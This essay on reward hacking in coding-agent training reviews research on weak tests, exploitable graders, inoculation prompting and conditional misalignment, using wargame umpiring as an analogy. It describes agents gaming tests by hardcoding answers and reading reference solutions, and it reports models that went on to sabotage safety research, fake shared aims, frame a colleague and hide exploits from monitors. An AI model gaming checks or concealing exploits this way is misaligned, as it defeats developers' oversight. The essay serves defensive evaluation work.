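Rajan used this method on the recorded attempts at programming tasks used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model. Its developers had kept only attempts that passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the resulting programs beside the official solutions, and 19.4 percent gave a different answer on a case that the task described. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a different order of results. After a further review by a model, Rajan counted 6.9 percent of the 873 as wrong, including one that had dropped the security checks from a login service. SWE-agent-LM-32B had therefore been trained partly on faulty programs that its developers had accepted as correct.

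The second test can be wrong too. In Rajan's repair experiments, 61.9 percent of the new tests that gave a clear pass or fail rejected the official solution. The official solution isn't always better than the recorded answer, which followed the task description more closely in 15 of the harmless cases. To address this risk, Gomez had two models from different companies write separate checking programs from the problem statements alone. The two programs had no genuine disagreements over 424 disputed runs.

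Some grader faults escape both attacking agents and ordinary tests. Rajan took correct answers to 40 scientific tasks, damaged them in known ways and submitted them to the graders. Five graders accepted answers that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so it gave full marks even after Rajan replaced the locations of the best results with "not a number". Rajan's earlier attacks had failed against all five because the attacking agents were looking for shortcuts, not loose tolerances.

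A second test is often better evidence in programming than in wargaming. Testing a program on new data reproduces how people will use it, while a second wargame is still only a simulation of war. The second test is also cheap, since generating the comparisons for the 873 programs cost about $46. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, hiding all the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero but also lowered honest performance. Letting agents read some tests and keeping others hidden for the final score is a reasonable compromise.

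### One task from playtest to replay

A small invented task shows how these practices fit together. An agent must write a function that removes duplicate e-mail addresses from a list. The function should ignore case, treating Ann@example.org and ann@example.org as the same address, and keep the first version of each address, in the original order. The tests use three lists, all in lower case and alphabetical order.

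**Playtest.** A hacker agent passes by storing the three expected answers in a table. It then finds another program that passes by removing exact duplicates and sorting the rest.

**Ruling.** The developer records that both programs passed the written tests, then voids both passes and notes why. The table is plainly an exploit. The sorting program could be an honest mistake if another agent submitted it, because the tests would not have revealed the error.

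A developer reviews an earlier evaluation in which 1,000 of 1,250 runs passed. The developer runs the 1,000 passing programs on an unsorted list with capital letters, and 30 fail. The developer then reads the transcripts of those 30 runs and finds that 5 agents used a table of answers and 25 sorted the list by mistake. The correction lowers the pass rate from 80 percent to 77.6 percent (970 of 1,250). Of the 30 agents, only the 5 that used a table count as cheating.

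**Repair.** A fixer agent proposes two tests. The first expects every address in lower case. The reference solution fails this test because it keeps the first version of each address as written, so the developer discards the test. The second test creates a new unsorted list with mixed capitals each time it runs. The reference solution passes and both of the hacker's programs fail, so the developer keeps this test.

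In the **replay**, the hacker attacks again and finds the reference solution in a folder it can read. The developer moves the grader and the solution to a separate sandbox and restarts the attack. The developer also runs saved honest programs through the new tests and has a fresh solver attempt the task. The developer can release the task when the hacker fails and the solver succeeds, then test it again when a stronger hacker becomes available.

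Researchers have tested attack, repair and replay together in loops like the one Zeng and colleagues ran. Adding a recorded ruling and a review of earlier runs is still a proposal, although Gomez and Rajan have each used parts of it.

### When the model has already learned

The developer in this example could void 30 scores because the runs came from an evaluation. If they had come from training, the model would already have received rewards for five tables of answers, and correcting the record would not undo the effect of those rewards on the model. The developer could retrain from an earlier saved version without the bad runs, but that takes time and computing power. Playtesting therefore matters more before training than before an evaluation.

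The evidence is less clear on how much weak tests harm a model's skill. Rajan cites one project that strengthened its tests and reported better training results. In a separate preregistered experiment, leaky tests changed scores on new problems by only 0.20 points.

The effect on behaviour may be more serious. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes experiments that Anthropic published in November 2025. Models that learned to exploit coding environments later sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share their developers' aims. Of the remedies Anthropic tried, inoculation prompting most reliably prevented the exploits from leading to these other behaviours.

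Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that it may use an exploit in that environment. The nearest equivalent in wargaming would be an instructor telling a NAVTAG class that today they may use the clock to beat the computer. An officer in the class would still learn the trick, but he would have less reason to conclude that he is someone who ignores the purpose of an exercise.

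Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with the openly available Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. The instructions included hints about how to cheat, and in the runs that learned to cheat, the model cheated almost every time by the end. It also became more misaligned on other tests, including one in which it could frame a human colleague for a financial offence to expand its own role. When they added to the training instructions that passing the tests was the only goal and that exploiting them was acceptable in this case, the model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to.

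The permission had to be present during the training itself. The researchers also prepared the model beforehand with about 56,000 artificial documents that described exploits as a helpful way to find faults. The model came to speak well of exploiting tests, but after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had no preparation. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit even from inoculation prompting on the models they tested, so the method may not work everywhere.

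It can also hide a problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with instructions that asked for wrong answers. The model behaved well on unrelated questions under ordinary conditions. When the training instructions reappeared, 21.6 percent of its answers to those unrelated questions were misaligned if it had learned from another model's answers, and 11.6 percent if it had learned from its own.

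In another experiment, the model learned to write insecure code while being told it was a malicious assistant. Later, it gave misaligned answers even when given a harmless instruction to be truth-seeking. An officer would understand that the instructor's permission ended with the class, but a model may misbehave under any prompt that resembles the one it trained with.

These experiments were small, and most did not use reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues say that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its production models, in a process where the model learns from its own attempts and writes out its reasoning. Both features usually reduced the problem in the researchers' tests but did not remove it. Developers who use the method therefore need to test the finished model with prompts like those from training as well as ordinary ones.

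### Can umpiring work on a model?

If a judge's discretionary score determines the reward, training will favour whatever the judge likes. A team of officers might learn an umpire's preferences in an afternoon, while a model in training can explore a grader's preferences over millions of attempts. Downes-Martin's description of umpires as the dominant players would then be almost literally true of the judge.

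One proposal for limiting what a model can gain by persuading a judge is to give the judge less power. In training, for example, the judge might be able to cancel a pass from the tests but never grant one. A model that persuaded the judge would then get no more than its test score. This would not help if the tests were weak and the judge easy to persuade.

Models can also exploit rewards for good behaviour. According to Gomez, OpenAI has proposed rewarding models in training for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. A model could learn to call every difficult task broken, so the grader would have to check each report against independently confirmed faults.

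Models lack an officer's professional stake in training, which is another objection to using umpiring practices with them. An officer who cheats may later have to fight without the skills he was supposed to learn, and his colleagues may find out. But that stake didn't stop the NAVTAG officer from watching the clock. Umpires have never relied on it entirely, so the National Training Center takes a vehicle away from a crew that breaks the berm rule.

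Separate sandboxes and second tests do not depend on a model's motives. Reporting tools need its cooperation, which Gomez's results with the Gemini models show a developer can't count on. It therefore makes sense to secure the grader first and treat the model's reports as an extra source of information.

Penalising the exploits that monitors detect may also teach a model to hide them. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes a similar risk when rewards are based on a model's written reasoning. Fixing the test is safer where possible, because the exploit then stops earning a reward whether or not a monitor notices it.
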